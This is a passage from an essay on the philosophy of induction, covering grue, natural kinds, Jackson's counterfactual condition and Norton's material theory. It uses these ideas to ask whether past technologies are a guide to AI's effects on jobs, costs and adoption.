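They also found, unexpectedly, that technologies that improved faster improved more irregularly. The rate of improvement accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in irregularity. This is a useful overhypothesis because someone who knows only how fast a new technology is getting cheaper can make a fair guess at how irregular its progress will be.

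The direction of the errors is less consistent. Among the 53 technologies, progress over periods longer than about eleven years tended to be slightly slower than forecast. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a 2021 test on six energy technologies in which both experts and statistical models tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall. A forecaster who has seen only one of these results might adjust new forecasts in the wrong direction.

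When a technology's costs fall, they tend to fall by a fairly steady percentage, and forecast errors grow in much the same way from one technology to the next. But the percentage differs enormously between technologies, as does the time they take to spread. Someone forecasting the cost of running AI models could reasonably use the pattern of errors from other technologies, but would have to estimate the rate of improvement from data on AI.

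### The assumption behind the calculation

All these calculations treat the technologies as exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand gives reason to expect one to turn out differently from another. Nagy and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that their key assumption allowed them to view any technology "as being drawn from an ensemble".

Exchangeable things need not be alike. The bags in Goodman's stack are exchangeable before anyone opens them, even though some turn out to be red and others blue. But a spinning machine from 1779 and a mobile network from 2009 are not exchangeable for somebody who knows that adoption lags have been shrinking. That person can try treating each technology's deviation from a trend as exchangeable instead, but must first choose the trend.

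No amount of data on past technologies can show that AI is exchangeable with them. The data don't include AI, so the lags for ships and telephones are equally probable whether or not AI comes from the same population. The odds that it does are therefore the same after 31 technologies, or 3,100, as they were before any. More past cases improve the estimate of T, and so the forecast for AI if it belongs to that population, but they are not evidence that it does.

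AI's own early data can change the odds, as the reading of 10 years did in the invented example. But the forecaster still needs some idea of what to expect from a technology outside the stack, and cannot get it from the stack itself.

Overhypotheses also have rivals. Suppose that every bag so far has been all black or all white, and that the first marble from a new bag is green. Someone who had learned that each bag holds a single colour will expect the rest of the bag to be green, but someone who had learned that each bag is either all black or all white will have no idea what to expect. The earlier bags supported both overhypotheses equally well. If AI turns out to spread or improve at a rate outside anything on record, what forecasters should conclude will likewise depend on which overhypothesis they took from the past.

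Kemp and colleagues extended their model so that it could sort categories into kinds. They gave it two examples from each of four categories. In two categories the examples were solid and matched in shape, and in the other two they were not solid and matched in material. The model sorted the categories into two kinds, roughly objects and substances. It then placed a new solid thing with the objects and predicted that others of its category would share its shape. The researchers had supplied the list of features, which included solidity. To use such a model to test whether AI belongs with past technologies, somebody would have to decide whether the list should include saving labour, making plans or holding a conversation.

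The model also needs a prior probability that the next category will start a new kind. After n categories, it is

0.5 / (n + 0.5)

so after 31 technologies it would be about 1.6 per cent. The researchers chose the 0.5 in advance, and with 31 in its place the same formula gives even odds. They acknowledged that their method does not produce overhypotheses "out of thin air". A forecaster could try to estimate the number from how often earlier technologies turned out to be a new kind of thing, but this would assume that AI is exchangeable with those technologies in how likely it is to be something new.

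## Whether AI belongs to the class, and how the past cases were selected

Anyone who applies data on past technologies, such as looms and tractors, to AI needs a reason beyond the data to think they are relevant. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith pointed out two different reasons for drawing conclusions about unobserved cases from observed ones. People may have drawn the observed cases at random, or they may know that all the cases belong to the same kind.

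### Random samples

Suppose an archive holds 10,000 patents and a clerk draws 400 at random. She finds that 30 per cent either date from a Tuesday or name an inventor called John. The share in the whole archive very probably lies between 25 and 35 per cent, even though nobody would call these patents a natural class. The margin depends mostly on how many patents she drew, and would be the same for a property that historians cared about.

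Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, describe ideal conditions for this sort of inference. Every possible sample of a given size must have the same chance of selection, and things must keep their properties whichever sample is drawn. A patent, for example, has the same date whether or not the clerk picks it. But suppose a stone counts as "grue" if it is green and in the sample, or blue and outside it. A green stone would then stop being grue if the jeweller left it out of the sample, which violates the second condition. The conditions therefore exclude "grue" but allow the clerk's odd property.

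Natural properties still do better when the sample is small, according to Thorn and Schurz. This may be because members of a natural class tend to be alike, so a few of them are a better guide to the rest. If half of a population has a property, the share in a random sample of four will typically be off by about 25 percentage points, compared with about 7 points if 98 per cent has it.

The past technologies are not a random sample from a population that includes AI. A historian listing important inventions in 1990 could not have included a present-day language model. Historians also tend to pick inventions that succeeded. AT&T launched the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, in 1964, but few people wanted one, so it rarely appears in accounts of how machines changed work.

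Campbell and Franklin, in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend D. C. Williams's argument from large samples and consider it misguided to object that the sample may not be random. Even if they are right in general, a few dozen inventions are not a large sample, and we know a good deal that sets looms apart from language models.

### What makes the members of a kind alike

A projection from past technologies to AI must therefore rest on kinds, where a few instances can be enough, as they were for Mill's chemist. Sankey's *Induction and Natural Kinds Revisited* gives the example of inferring from observed platypuses that all platypuses have webbed feet. A zoologist can generalize from three platypuses only because there is a reason why platypuses resemble one another.

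W. V. Quine explained kinds in terms of similarity. In one version he considered, we pick a typical member and an outsider, and the kind consists of everything that resembles the typical member more than the outsider does. If the typical member is a green emerald and the outsider is a blue one, the kind includes other green emeralds, no matter when anyone examines them. Quine admitted that similarity was not much clearer than the idea of a kind, and thought that mature sciences learn to do without it. Chemists, for example, can compare molecules instead.

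Similarity does little to settle whether AI belongs to the class of past technologies. Suppose the power loom is a typical member of the class and the weaver is outside it. Companies make and sell language models, as they did looms, but a language model can also write a letter or follow instructions for an unfamiliar job, as a weaver can. Whether it resembles the loom more than the weaver depends on which of these similarities matter, and how to determine that is the problem raised by the new riddle of induction.

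Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argues that many kinds are clusters of properties that often occur together because some mechanism brings them together. For example, the members of a species share much of their anatomy and behaviour, and interbreeding helps to maintain the resemblance. No single property needs to be present in every member, and a population that is turning into a new species may not clearly belong to either the old species or the new one.

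Boyd thought a class needs a mechanism of this sort only if people use it to predict or explain things. Biologists had to discover what a gene is, but people can define "fish fork" more or less as they like, because nobody makes important predictions about fish forks. He also thought scientists always judge projectibility against their background theories. A generalization is projectible to the extent that it fits what the best-confirmed theories imply about the subject.

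Mechanisms matter because they let us infer one property from another. Sankey describes how Hilary Kornblith used Boyd's clusters to explain why induction works. If any combination of properties could occur as easily as any other, we could not find some of them together and infer the rest. Sankey doubts that the account extends from living things to chemicals, and prefers to say that all members of a natural kind share the same essential properties. That seems reasonable for electrons, but it is hard to think of an essential property that would make tractors and telephones alike in their effects on employment.

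Ruth Millikan's account suits machines better. *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (Millikan 2021) describes kinds whose members are alike because of their shared history. The members may have been copied from one another or from the same model, or they may have developed in the same continuing environment, and often both are true. Her best example is a car, the 1969 Plymouth Valiant. Every Valiant was built from one plan, with the same materials and machines, so an owner could learn from a neighbour's Valiant that the fenders rust if the car stays outdoors and that the ball joints wear out long before the engine.

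Chairs are a looser kind. Most makers copy earlier chairs, and all chairs have to fit human bodies, so when someone offers to bring a chair, we can usually predict roughly what it will be like. Generalizations about such kinds usually have exceptions. Manx cats have no tails, but seeing tails on other cats still gives us good reason to expect one on the next cat. In *Reply to Boyd on Historical Kinds and the Special Sciences* (2014), Millikan attributes such exceptions to variety in the gene pool and in the environments where animals grow up, rather than to bad copying.

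Jade shows how a class can fail to be a kind although its members look alike. The word covers two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, which share many properties but for different reasons. A jeweller who discovers something new about nephrite therefore has no good reason to expect it of jadeite, and would be right only by luck if she predicted it.

### Whether "technology" is a kind

The inventors of the telephone did not copy the loom, so technologies do not form a kind in the way that Valiants do. But technologies have developed in much the same environment. For two centuries, companies have built machines to sell, engineers have studied earlier designs, and the customers have been human. Machines sold in market economies may therefore be a rough historical kind, though probably a looser one than chairs.

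This would explain why some generalizations about technologies hold up fairly well. For example, companies copy products that sell, and new machines have faults that their makers discover only when customers start using them. AI companies operate in the same environment. They hire engineers from the same universities as other companies and sell to many of the same customers, so we can reasonably expect both generalizations to hold for AI products.

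New jobs are harder to project, because they are not a feature of the machine. Weavers and farmhands found other work mostly because of what they and the people who hired them were like. An optimist about AI and jobs may therefore do better to generalize about displaced workers than about technologies. Human beings are a historical kind in Millikan's sense, since they share a gene pool and copy one another's habits. People who lose their jobs to AI will presumably be as able to learn a new trade as the farmhands were, and customers will go on wanting new things, as Polemic Paine stressed. But whether anybody pays a displaced worker to supply those things depends partly on what else could supply them, and that is part of the environment that AI might change.

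A pessimist who generalizes from people to AI has a similar difficulty. One such generalization was that systems able to do most cognitive work take up new kinds of work, but its only instances were people. Millikan argued that different mechanisms can perform the same function without being alike in any other way, so human psychology and robot psychology would have to be different sciences. She made an exception for robots whose designers had copied the principles from people. Companies train language models on human writing, so there has been some copying. That is a reason to expect a model to share some habits of human writers, including bad ones, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to move from one occupation to another as people did.

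Thomasson (2003) argued that theories of kinds developed for independent natural objects do not fully apply to artefacts and institutions. One difference is that the people who make an artefact partly decide what kind of thing it is. Chair makers, for example, could not have been wrong all along about what chairs are for. But the makers of the combine harvester did not decide where farmhands' children would find work, and could be as ignorant about that as early zoologists were about whales.

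Hacking (2007) writes in *Natural Kinds* that Goodman thought there was nothing general to say about which kinds are natural, except that some are relevant for particular purposes. That seems right for technologies. For example, "technology sold in a market economy" is an acceptable class for predicting faults in new products but a doubtful one for predicting employment.

### Regularities that depend on social arrangements

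Goodman used being a third son as his example of a property that nobody should project. *Inductive Reasoning Involving Social Kinds* (Emerick and Hildebrand 2023) compares third sons with first sons. In many past societies the eldest son had a special social position, so people could predict a good deal about a man from knowing he was a first son. Being born first is no more natural a property than being born third. The predictions worked because of social customs such as inheritance by the eldest son, and they would stop working if those customs changed.

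Emerick and Hildebrand give several reasons to be careful with regularities of this sort. Social groups change quickly, and their example is that fashionable people in Seattle did not always have so many moustaches and tattoos. People also react to how others classify them, and may begin to behave as others expect. Predictions can also produce their own evidence. If the police watch one group more closely, they will find more of its crimes, and the resulting figures will seem to justify watching it.

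They therefore say that before we base a policy on such a regularity, we should be able to explain why it has held, make sure that the same conditions apply to the new cases, and consider whether acting on the prediction would change the outcome.

The return of jobs after past inventions is a regularity of this sort. It held in countries where children could go to school and learn things their parents had not known, and where employers could not get most new work done without hiring somebody. Neither condition is a law of nature. Predicting that jobs will return could also affect whether they do. A government confident of new jobs might close its retraining schemes and leave people unable to do those jobs, while one that fears mass unemployment might spend enough on retraining to prevent some of it.

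Some predictions from past cases don't require a complete explanation. A shopkeeper can expect more customers on Saturday without knowing exactly why people shop at weekends, because she has seen hundreds of Saturdays and the next one will probably be much like the last. Someone who predicts the effects of AI from past technologies has far fewer cases, and they are less alike.

### General-purpose technologies

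Perhaps "technology" is too broad a class. Economists often compare AI with a much smaller group, the general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term in the 1990s for technologies that many industries use, that keep improving, and that help those industries invent things of their own. Electricity is a standard example. Factory owners who put a small motor on each machine no longer had to arrange the machines around one central engine, and some later redesigned the whole factory.

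AI seems to fit this definition well, but fitting it is weaker evidence than it may appear. The definition describes what a technology does, so some statements about the class are true by definition. Millikan makes a similar point about water heaters. If a trade directory lists only devices that keep water at a constant temperature, every water heater in it will have a thermostat, but nobody has discovered a law about water heaters. Likewise, economists did not discover that general-purpose technologies spread across the economy, since they would not have listed a technology that didn't.

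Most forecasts concern something outside the definition, such as whether employment recovers. To project that from steam and electricity to AI, we need a reason why technologies that fit the definition should also be alike in this respect. Otherwise the class may be like jade, which is two different minerals under one name. The definition does suggest a reason for a different forecast, about how quickly the benefits arrive. If a technology's benefits depend on what its users invent, they will arrive only as fast as those inventions can be made. This was true of steam and electricity and should be true of AI, although AI may do some of the inventing.

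Another problem is that economists could tell electricity was a general-purpose technology because they had seen it spread, while forecasters have to classify AI before it has finished spreading. Anyone who assigns AI to this class is therefore assuming that it will be a great success.

The economic historian Alexander Field questioned in 2008 whether economic history needed the concept of a general purpose technology, partly because its criteria are loose. Most scholars accept steam, electricity and information technology as members of the class but disagree about other candidates. Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 in 2005, starting with the domestication of plants and including writing and the three-masted sailing ship. Three cases make a very small sample, and nobody has employment figures for many of those on the longer list. A forecaster can also choose between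 the lists after seeing which one gives the better answer.

### Jackson's condition

In 1975 Frank Jackson proposed a test that does not require us to decide which classes are kinds. Suppose a diner has seen lobsters only on plates, and all of them were red. She knows they would not have been red if they had not been cooked, so having seen them gives her no reason to expect lobsters in the sea to be red.

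More generally, suppose all the observed As are both B and H. If they would not have been B without being H, they do not support the claim that As that are not H are B. For the diner, A is "lobster", B is "red" and H is "cooked".

In the emerald case, H is the property of being examined before t. A green emerald that a jeweller examined last week would still have been green if nobody had examined it before t, so it can support the claim that later emeralds are green. But it would not have been grue, because a green stone that nobody examines before t is not grue, so it cannot support the claim that later emeralds are grue.

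"Emerose" shows that the condition needs a small addition. As stated, the condition allows someone to conclude that later emeroses, which are roses, will be green, because a green emerald would still have been green if nobody had examined it before t. But the emerald would not have been an emerose, since the only emeroses first examined later are roses. In 1980 Jackson and Robert Pargetter revised the condition to require that the observed things would still have been A as well as B.

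The argument about jobs is that past labour-saving technologies were followed by other work for the people they displaced, so AI will be too. But looms, tractors and spreadsheets all needed people to do the thinking, to a large extent, and AI of the sort that Tao Lin expects would not. We therefore need to know whether farmhands would have found other work if the combine harvester had not needed people to do the thinking.

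The answer depends on what such a harvester could do. If it could only plan its own route through a field, a few more drivers would have lost their jobs, and they could have followed the other farmhands into factories and offices. But AI would be available in factories and offices too. The comparable case is a 1940 in which any employer could rent, for less than a clerk's wage, a machine that kept the accounts, answered letters and learned whatever new job came up. Some farmhands' children would still have found work, perhaps as nurses or wherever customers preferred a person, but it is hard to believe that as many would have become typists.

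The history of farming is therefore much weaker evidence about such an AI than about a better harvester. Jackson's condition can remove a reason to expect new jobs, but predicting that there will be none, or that mass unemployment will follow, requires separate evidence.

The result can be different for another property of the same machines. Early locomotives often broke down, partly because their makers had not yet seen all the ways a locomotive could fail. They would surely have broken down at least as often if they had also planned their own journeys. So their unreliability is still some reason to expect faults in a new AI system, even one that does all its own thinking.

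Machines also differ in how much thinking they require from people. Spreadsheets took over a lot of arithmetic that clerks used to do, so a forecaster can learn more from what happened to those clerks than from another case like the loom. For the same reason, the past is a better guide to AI systems that still need people to plan and check their work than to systems that do not.

### How to know what would have happened

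The condition is only useful if we can tell what would have happened without H. A believer in grue could insist that the jeweller's emerald would have been blue, and so still grue, if nobody had examined it before t. *Counterfactuals and Grue* replies that this is a claim about the physical world, and that everything we know about minerals and light counts against it. Using that knowledge to judge a newly invented word does not beg the question, because we acquired the knowledge without first deciding whether to project "grue".

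The believer might instead agree with us about the physical facts but judge similarity differently, counting a world where the emerald was blue as closer to ours than one where it stayed green. The paper argues that the believer then no longer means what we mean by "would have been".

Forecasters have no equivalent of mineralogy to settle whether farmhands would still have found work if machines had been able to think. Optimists and pessimists can at least look for cases in which H was partly absent, such as clerks who worked with spreadsheets. This takes longer than citing two centuries of machines, but the two views make different predictions about few cases from that period.

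Jackson's condition also depends on someone thinking of the right H. Thorn and Schurz show that conditions of this sort cannot exclude every bad inference, because one can always make up a property that satisfies them. Suppose someone's past cases are a loom, a locomotive and a tractor, and he notices that each either has a shuttle, runs on rails, pulls a plough or ends paid work. The loom would still have had a shuttle if it had done its own thinking, just as the locomotive would still have run on rails and the tractor would still have pulled a plough. So with "needed people to do the thinking" as H, the condition does not rule out projecting this property onto AI. But AI has no shuttle, rails or plough, so if it has the property, it must end paid work.

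### Freitag's version

Wolfgang Freitag's version of the test deals with this case more directly, because it is about how we know that the past cases had the property. He calls a property discriminating if we know it applies to everything in our sample and nothing outside it. Nobody should project such a property, since we already know it does not carry over. Freitag adds that nobody should project a property if our evidence for it depends on our evidence for a discriminating one.

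We know that the emeralds examined so far are grue only because we know they were examined before t, which isn't true of any emerald first examined later. Freitag's rule therefore forbids projecting "grue". It also rules out the argument about shuttles and ploughs. The only evidence that past machines had the invented property is that each had a shuttle, rails or a plough, and we know that AI has none of these.

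More plausible arguments can contain the same mistake. A pessimist might say that every technology has either left most of the thinking to people or put nearly everyone out of work. An optimist might make the same claim with "made nearly everyone rich" as the second option. Both claims fit every machine before AI, but only because those machines left most of the thinking to people. If AI does not, the claims imply opposite outcomes, and the past cases support neither.

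Freitag's rule does not exclude the ordinary claim that displaced workers find other jobs. Economists know what happened to the farmhands from censuses and wage records, without needing to know how much thinking a harvester's driver still had to do. But Jackson's condition may still exclude projecting the claim onto AI, because the farmhands' new jobs may have depended on how little the harvester could do. It is therefore worth applying both tests, since they detect different faults.

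Thorn and Schurz also found a case in which Freitag's rule gives the wrong answer. Tamara has a sensor that detects only whether things are grue, and she does not know whether t has passed. She finds that all the emeralds in her sample are grue, and only then learns that it is now exactly t. She must therefore have examined them all before t, so they are green. Her evidence for "green" depends on the date and her evidence for "grue" does not, so under the rule she should project "grue". But she now knows as well as anyone that her emeralds are green, and should expect the next one to be green too.

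This is unlikely to trouble forecasters, since nobody has a sensor that can detect whether displaced workers found jobs but can't separate that fact from the date. But it shows that how people learned a fact doesn't always indicate whether they can project it.

### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and eventually wrings its neck. Russell remarked that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have helped the chicken. People who worry about AI sometimes tell this story to people who find the past reassuring.

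In Jackson's terms, A is a day of the chicken's life, B is "the man brings food", and H is "the chicken is still too small to eat". Although the chicken doesn't know it, the man would have stopped bringing food if the chicken had already been big enough to eat, so the days on which he fed it are no evidence of what he will do once it is.

Philosophers who accept some version of the condition disagree about such cases. As *Counterfactuals and Grue* explains, Jackson's version concerns what the reasoner knows, Samir Okasha's concerns what the reasoner believes, and Godfrey-Smith's concerns what is true. The chicken reasoned well by Jackson's standard and badly by Godfrey-Smith's. Both verdicts seem sensible, because we would not call the chicken foolish but would not want to rely on its forecast.

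A chicken that could ask questions might have done better by changing the class. It had counted days, and there were many of them, all alike. If it had counted chickens, it would have found that the man fed all of them and that none grew old. People who want to know how a civilization fares after it builds machines more capable than itself cannot do this, because they know of no other civilization that has tried. (A chicken that is still counting is also one that nobody has killed yet, and a similar selection effect can distort safety records.)

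The story of the chicken shows that a long record can end, but not that any particular record will. One could apply it equally well to the sunrise. It is persuasive because the reader knows why the man is feeding the chicken. Anyone who applies it to AI has to say what corresponds to the man's plan to eat the chicken, and give some evidence for it.

### The reply that AI is different

Optimists can fairly complain that it is too easy to argue that AI is different. If someone points out that people found new work after every earlier invention, those who argue this can reply that AI will be able to do the new work too. They can say that a sufficiently intelligent system will find a way round any practical obstacle, and that the weaknesses of present systems do not matter because the argument is about later ones. Nobody has built these later systems, so they can be given whatever abilities the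 argument needs, and no evidence from history or present AI can count against it.

They also point out that every technology was different from those before it. The telegraph was the first machine to carry messages across a continent in minutes, and the steam engine let factories operate away from rivers. If an important difference were enough reason to disregard the past, nobody could ever have learned anything from the history of technology.

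Those who think AI is different reply that they can describe a mechanism. In 1900 nobody could have explained how electricity would do a lawyer's job, but it is easy to explain how AI might do it. They can still accept that the spread of earlier technologies may be a good guide to how companies will adopt AI, even if the fact that electricity did not replace lawyers is a poor guide to whether AI will replace them.

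Jackson's condition suggests that a difference between AI and past technologies counts only if it bears on why the past cases turned out as they did. The same difference may therefore matter for one forecast and not for another.

| Difference | What happened in the past | Does the difference count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI runs in distant data centres, while looms stood in the mill. | Displaced workers found other jobs. | Hardly. Weavers did not find other jobs because the looms were nearby. |
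| AI may be able to learn new jobs as they appear. | Displaced workers found other jobs. | Yes. Employers hired people partly because machines could not learn those jobs. |
| AI may be able to learn new jobs as they appear. | New machines had faults that their makers discovered only in use. | Probably not. Being able to learn would not have shown the makers every fault in advance. |
| AI can help to design better AI. | Many technologies became cheaper at a fairly steady rate. | Yes. Human engineers made many of the improvements, and there were only so many of them. |

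Anyone who says that AI is different must identify what produced the past outcomes and give some reason to think that AI lacks it, not just that it could. Crows are black because of a pigment called melanin, and a crow without it would be white. We should still expect the next crow to be black, because very few crows lack melanin. The diner, however, has reason to expect the lobsters in the sea to differ from hers, since she knows that nobody has cooked them.

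This partly answers the optimists' complaint. Someone who says that AI will be able to learn new jobs as they appear can predict how quickly and cheaply it will do so, and others can check. If an AI system needs years of expensive preparation for each new occupation, AI is more like the harvester than the pessimists thought. If it can learn an unfamiliar job in an afternoon from the instructions a new employee would get, the harvester is a poor guide to what happens next.

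## Which facts would make the regularity carry over

Someone who knows which facts made a pattern hold can often work out whether it will hold in a new case. Norton (2003) argues in *A Material Theory of Induction* that every reasonable induction depends on facts of this kind about its subject, not on a universal rule such as "some A are B, so all A are B". On his view, each fact supports inductions only within its own subject. We can call these licensing facts, because they permit inferences that would otherwise be unreasonable.

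### Bismuth and wax

Norton's main example compares two inferences. Some samples of bismuth, a metal, melt at 271°C, so all samples of bismuth do. Some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples of wax do. Both have the same form, but chemists accept the first on the strength of a few samples, and nobody should accept the second. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. "Wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, which need not melt at the same temperature. (The word "generally" matters, because a few elements, such as sulphur, come in several forms with different melting points.)

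Requiring A to be a uniform class doesn't save the rule. Norton points out that without mentioning particular facts about bismuth and wax, we can only say that a "uniform" class is one for which the rule works. The fact about elements is more informative. It covers melting points but not the size or shape of the lumps, so chemists can also use it to decide which properties to project.

Facts like this also affect what people should conclude from repeated failure. Early chemists had never turned lead into gold or made organic substances out of inorganic ones. Once chemists understood elements and compounds, they could infer that no chemical process would ever turn lead into gold, but they had no such reason to give up on making organic substances. Similarly, someone who argues that machines will never run a large company because none has done so yet needs to say what prevents it.

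Norton's approach has the practical advantage that the remaining risk of being wrong depends on a particular claim that people can investigate. Nobody knows how to measure the reliability of "some A are B, so all A are B" in general, but a chemist who is unsure whether a substance is an element can find out.

### How to continue 1, 3, 5, 7

A licensing fact can do more to justify a projection than a great many observations. In his later book *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton asks how the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 continues. The next number is 9 if these are the odd numbers, 11 if they are the odd primes with 1 included, and 2 if they are the decimal digits of 359/2,645. Without further information, there is no reason to prefer any of these.

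Galileo faced this problem when he studied falling bodies. In successive equal intervals of time, a body falls distances in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. Galileo had no standard unit of time, but he knew he got the same ratios whatever interval he used. Doubling the interval adds the distances in pairs. If the sequence continues with the odd numbers, the sums are 4, 12, 20 and 28, again in the ratios 1 to 3 to 5 to 7. If it continues after 7 with the primes 11 and 13, the sums are 4, 12 and 24, in the ratios 1 to 3 to 6, so that continuation fails because its ratios change with the interval.

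Later mathematics shows how much this fact excludes. If the ratios are the same for every choice of interval, the distance fallen in interval number t must be proportional to

t^p − (t − 1)^p

for some positive number p. The second distance is three times the first, so 2^p − 1 = 3 and p is 2. This gives the odd numbers for ever. Two measurements are enough for someone who knows that the unit of time makes no difference, whereas a thousand measurements would not settle the next number for someone who knew nothing of the kind.

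People who argue from the history of technology usually try to strengthen their case by listing more inventions. If Norton is right, they would often do better to find out what the outcomes they already cite depended on.

### Grue and the facts that break the tie

Goodman's riddle needs "green" and "grue" to be perfectly symmetrical, but for real emeralds they are not. Norton considers what would follow if they were.

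Suppose that at time t every length and every duration in the universe doubles and every mass halves. If we leave gravity aside, the laws of physics stay the same, as do the speed of light and Planck's constant. An emerald that reflected green light, at a frequency of 550 terahertz, now reflects infrared light at 275 terahertz. But all clocks run at half their former speed, and eyes and instruments have changed in step, so no experiment could reveal the difference. Norton concludes that "emeralds stay green" and "emeralds turn infrared" are probably two descriptions of the same facts. We should not expect an account of induction to choose between them, just as we would not expect it to choose between miles and kilometres.

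In ordinary cases, further facts break the symmetry. Gems of one type generally have the same colour, but they don't generally match in whether they are grue. This justifies inferring that unexamined emeralds are green, but not that they are grue.

A follower of Goodman will ask how we know that gems of one type examined after t will have the same colour as those examined earlier, since every gem anyone has examined was examined before t. Norton accepts that we learned this by further inductions in mineralogy and chemistry, so his answer to the riddle is only as good as his account of how people learn the facts that license inductions.

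The rival generalizations about displaced workers are far from symmetrical. They predict different things about wages, vacancies and what employers will pay for, so some facts should favour one over the other, although they may be hard to find.

### Where the licensing facts come from

Chemists learned that samples of an element are alike by testing some samples and generalizing. That was itself an induction, so by Norton's account it needed a licensing fact of its own. Kelly (2010), in *Hume, Norton, and Induction Without Rules*, asks us to imagine the moment just before anyone had learned anything by induction. People then knew only what they had observed, what followed from it by deduction, and perhaps some truths that need no observation. To make a first induction, they already had to know a licensing fact. But all of Norton's examples of licensing facts are things people needed induction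 to learn, so it seems that nobody could have made a first induction.

Norton could avoid this by saying that a licensing fact only has to be true, whether or not anyone knows it. Kelly thinks this would make the problem too easy. A defender of a universal rule could equally say that the rule is justified because we happen to live in a world where it works.

*A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction* (Norton, 2009) replies to an earlier version of Kelly's paper. Norton doubts that there was ever a time when people had observations but no general knowledge. Even to report that a ball is red, a person must know something general about balls and colours. He also argues that science is like an arch, whose stones support one another, and not a tower, in which each stone rests only on those below it. For example, astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's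 law of gravity implies that planets move in ellipses, and the elliptical orbits are in turn evidence for Newton's law. Just as builders hold up an unfinished arch with scaffolding, scientists begin with assumptions that they hope to support later.

Critics have not accepted this. Worrall (2010), in *For universal rules, against induction*, argues that local inductions still involve general principles, and that having to justify them threatens to bring back the old problem of induction. Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, grants that beliefs may support one another in a circle, but objects that Hume asked what justifies making an inductive inference, not what justifies a belief. Skeels also objects to the version in which unknown facts license inferences, because a person who does not know the facts has no way to decide which inferences to make.

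The critics seem to be right that Norton has not answered Hume. Inductions can support one another like the stones of an arch, but Norton allows that people could build different arches on the same ground. He mentions conspiracy theorists, who take the absence of evidence of a plot as evidence of how well the government hid it. He expects such reasoning to fail when people apply it to everyday life, but that expectation is another induction.

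Forecasters can accept this, since Hume's problem affects every forecast equally. But to decide which inferences to make, they need to know the licensing fact, or at least have good reason to believe it. They should also check whether any of the evidence for it comes from outside the record they want to extend. Suppose someone says that displaced workers will find new jobs because economies always create enough work. If the only evidence for this is that displaced workers found new jobs in the past, the supposed licensing fact merely restates the record. Chemists who generalize about bismuth have stronger support, because their evidence includes dozens of other elements and a theory of atoms.

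### A record that nobody can explain

Some inductions seem reasonable even when nobody knows a fact that would justify them. Richard Dawid raised this objection in 2015, using an example that Norton had invented for another purpose. In it, a tiny mass sits exactly on top of a perfectly smooth dome of a particular shape. Norton had shown that Newton's laws allow the mass to stay there forever, or to start sliding at any moment and in any direction without a push. The laws give no probabilities for these outcomes.

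*Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* (Peden 2021) discusses a version of the dome experiment that physicists run 20,000 times. Each time, the mass stays still for 16.8 seconds and then slides down. Most people would expect the same on the next trial, though neither the physics nor anything else known to the people in the example supports that expectation. Dawid suggested that "raw induction", without any licensing fact, may sometimes be reasonable.

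Norton answers that if the experiment makes physicists doubt that their theory is complete, they will look for a better one, and the new theory will supply the licensing fact. If they remain certain that it is complete, he argues, they have no reason to expect 16.8 seconds again, just as a gambler who is certain that a roulette wheel is fair should not expect black after a long run of black. Peden objects that the gambler knows the probability of black and that the spins are independent, whereas the theory of the dome gives no probabilities.

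Peden's defence of Norton relies on arithmetic about large samples, as D. C. Williams's argument did. If the experiment takes place only a finite number of times, more than 99 per cent of the possible sets of 20,000 trials will match the whole series to within one percentage point. Peden treats this as a fact about these particular trials, which can license the inference unless we have reason to think the sample is biased. He admits assuming that sliding after 16.8 seconds is not a property like "grue", and that Norton's theory still lacks an account of what counts as a reason to set such an inference aside.

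Peden's defence is plausible for 20,000 runs of one experiment, but it helps as little with the history of technology as Williams's argument did, because the past cases are few and all predate AI. A long record that nobody can explain may be some reason to expect more of the same in similar conditions, but it gives much less reason when the conditions change, since nobody knows which conditions mattered.

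### Uniform laws and changing rates

The principle of the uniformity of nature cannot justify every induction at once, because it does not specify in which respects nature is uniform. Norton quotes Wesley Salmon's 1953 verdict that every version of the principle is "either too strong to be true or else too weak to be useful".

Geologists had a version of this dispute that helps in thinking about technology. In the 1830s Charles Lyell argued that the causes now at work on the earth, such as rain, rivers and volcanoes, had shaped it throughout its history, and at about their present strength. In 1965 the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould separated two claims that geologists had treated as one. The first is that the laws of nature have stayed the same. The second is that processes have gone on at the same rate, or under the same conditions. Gould thought that every science assumes the first,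 and that the second is a claim about the earth's history and is often false.

Corals, for example, add a fine ridge of skeleton each day, and the ridges form yearly bands. In 1963 John Wells counted about 400 ridges a year in corals from the Devonian period, nearly 400 million years ago, which implies a day of about 22 hours. The law of gravity was the same then as it is now, and it explains why the number of days in a year has fallen, because the moon raises tides and the tides slow the earth's rotation.

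Mistaking one kind of uniformity for the other can lead people to reject a correct theory. In the 1920s J Harlen Bretz proposed that a gigantic flood had carved the dry channels of eastern Washington State. Many geologists resisted the idea, partly because nobody had ever seen a flood that large. Water behaved the same way then as it does now, but a glacier had dammed an enormous lake, and the dam gave way.

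Many forecasts about AI project a rate, for example that a technology takes decades to spread or that its cost falls by a tenth each year. These rates depended partly on conditions such as how quickly people could train new engineers. A forecast could be wrong even if, as its defenders may say, human nature and economics have not changed. So people who expect AI to make things happen faster do not have to believe that any law of economics will fail.

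### What happens when people can change the conditions

*Induction Ain't What It Used to Be* (Ćirković and Walker, 2021) argues that as technology advances, predictions from the past will become less reliable and our ability to predict the course of the universe will decline. The first premise is that intelligent beings will, over time, affect or be able to affect more and more of the universe. The second is that things intelligent beings can affect are harder to predict than things they cannot. Astronomy, for example, has a better record of prediction than the social sciences.

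Ćirković and Walker's main example is Halley's Comet. In 1945 astronomers could predict that it would pass closest to the sun in February 1986. They now predict that it will do so again on July 28, 2061. Instruments and theories have improved since 1945, yet Ćirković and Walker think we should be less confident of the 2061 date than astronomers in 1945 were of the 1986 date. Their reason is that by 2061 many governments and companies may be able to knock the comet off course. They imagine a Society for Thwarting Astronomical Predictions that plans to do it with a bomb.

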